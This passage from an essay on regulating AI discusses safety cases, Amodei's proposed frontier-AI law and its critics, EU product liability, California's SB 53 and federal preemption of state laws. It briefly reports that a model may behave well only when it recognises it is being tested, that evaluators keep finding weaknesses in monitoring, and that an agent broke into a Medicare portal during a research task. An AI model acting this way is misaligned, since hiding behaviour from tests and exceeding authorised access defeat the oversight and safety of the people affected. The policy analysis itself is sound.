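For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the main arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For far more powerful systems, the paper adds an argument that relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. The first three are all difficult to make for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures against a hardened network did not predict its successors' success, outside evaluators keep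 finding weaknesses in developers' monitoring, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Even an honest developer might be unable to complete the argument. Supporters of safety cases would answer that the model should then stay unreleased.

Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found its safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. A developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about the sixth.

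### Amodei's plan and its critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would go some way towards requiring proof before release. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to obey the law. He wants the industry to slow down, but he rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

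Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five parts of the plan.

- Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
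- Embedded evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the wait as 60 to 90 days.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its models for research on improving later ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait is far short of 60 days, which fits Amodei's argument that no one should treat self-regulation as a complete solution. He writes that if one company defects, the public is at risk however careful the others are.

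When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They supported the direction more than the details. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the labs signed at the White House.

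When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever bears the burden of proof usually loses, so where that burden falls matters as much as the power to block. OpenAI's proposal puts it on the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), puts it on the government. The bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. But according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. OpenAI treated Astra as having reached its Critical threshold because it could not rule this out, but a secretary with the same inconclusive tests might well lose the hearing.

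David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that keep out smaller ones. He argues that testing and reporting are fixed costs that a big lab can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $1 million outside audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but half the revenue of one that earns $2 million.

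In October, Sacks objected to the threshold in a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic, saying it would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations and eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces his post, in which he also allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 would address much of his complaint. But it would leave out small developers, and people can strip the safeguards from the downloadable models these developers release, a risk that safety advocates have long raised.

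Regulatory capture can also mean that companies write their own rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Exempting small firms does not prevent this. A uniform speed limit might suit the leading companies, because their competitors would have to slow down too. Legislators can use Amodei's ideas and still set the numbers themselves.

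### Making the firm pay

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe is about to enforce such rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

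The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which opacity can make almost impossible. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If it does comply but technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once she shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Under a recital, she does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove.

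The presumption could give a developer a financial reason to adopt a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. It is worth $500 million a year to society. If valid claims succeeded only half the time, and the developer could pay no more than $10 billion, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by 0.005 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $25 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the presumption let every valid claim succeed, the saving would rise to $50 million and the safeguard would pay for itself. The developer would still lose money on a safeguard that cost $60 million, because it could still pay no more than $10 billion in damages. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit, though insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

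The directive also lets a company escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence in some cases. Where the defence applies, the victim bears the loss caused by a limit that nobody knew about. The test is the general state of knowledge, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look for the defect.

None of this helps the woman the bank refused, because the directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her. It would also have used disclosure orders and presumptions to make it easier to prove claims under national law that someone's fault had caused harm through AI, including discrimination. The Commission announced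 in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. She can still sue under data protection or discrimination law, but without those presumptions.

### Gathering evidence first

California's SB 53 is a more patient approach. According to Singer and colleagues, the state trusts frontier companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and has them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check these disclosures. Singer and colleagues call this "trust but verify", a phrase from an earlier report to California's government, and hope the evidence will lead to better rules. The American Enterprise Institute also favours starting with transparency.

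This is the best option for avoiding bad rules, but so far California relies more on trust than on verification. Developers send the state summaries of their own assessments, and the state does not require audits like those in the law Illinois has passed. Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and that more should follow SB 53. Several of the people involved have since changed jobs. One writer went to Anthropic, an adviser went to OpenAI, and another writer joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

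OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal revealed a great deal about what an agent might do during an ordinary research task, but it would probably have fallen outside California's definition of a reportable incident. Evidence also does not lead to rules automatically, because companies can always ask for another year of study. A legislature could address both problems when it passes a disclosure law by defining incidents to include near misses and naming in advance the findings that would bring in stricter duties, such as a second unauthorised break-in by any company's agents.

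### Washington or the states?

U.S. states have written most of the country's AI rules so far, and the federal government has tried several times to stop them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later.

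In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had yet ruled. Colorado may have responded to the pressure anyway, since it replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

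Industry wants one national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and passed 131. The trade group estimates that overriding state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. This is weak evidence, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes will happen. But state rules do overlap, and some developers must already report incidents to different states on different deadlines.

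Congress has moved towards the states' position. A June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states only from adding duties for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that this leaves consumer protection and privacy to the states, so laws on refused loans should mostly survive. In November Trahan announced a further change to "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

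A federal floor would let states go on experimenting, which is valuable while nobody knows which rules work. It would also invite lawsuits over what "more protective" means. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a wide range of incidents, a court would have to decide whether New York's law, which gives them 72 hours to report a narrow range, is more protective. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. Another professor thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

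### One bank, two kinds of system

The regulator can let the bank use the credit model while its limits are still being studied, provided it makes the bank collect the missing evidence. The largest gap is whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bank refuses about 800 people a year, and the regulator could require it to lend to 40 of them, chosen at random. If the earlier test was right, about 22 would repay and 18 would default. One year's result could be off by 15 percentage points, and five years' combined results by about 7. The bank would pay for those defaults, which is fair, since it profits from the model. Meanwhile, the regulator could restrict the model to the conditions it was tested under and make the provider report how much less accurate a readable model would be. Liability adds little, because the EU directive does not cover a refused applicant's kind of loss.

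Learning from experience is a poor way to regulate a frontier model that might help kill thousands of people. No interpretable model can replace it, and the damages may exceed anything the developer could pay. For dangers this large, there is a good argument for making the developer prove safety before release, even though no one knows how to write a fully convincing safety case and some harmless models will be delayed. The argument is weaker for the same model's everyday mistakes, such as bad tax advice. These are numerous and mostly reversible, so incident reports and lawsuits can deal with many of them.

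If the bank builds its loan agent on a frontier model, both sets of rules apply. The developer's safety case might cover whether the model could break into the bank's payment system, but it would not cover how many good customers the agent turns away. The bank could still estimate how many good customers it rejects if it scored applicants with a separate model that it can test and used the agent only for paperwork.
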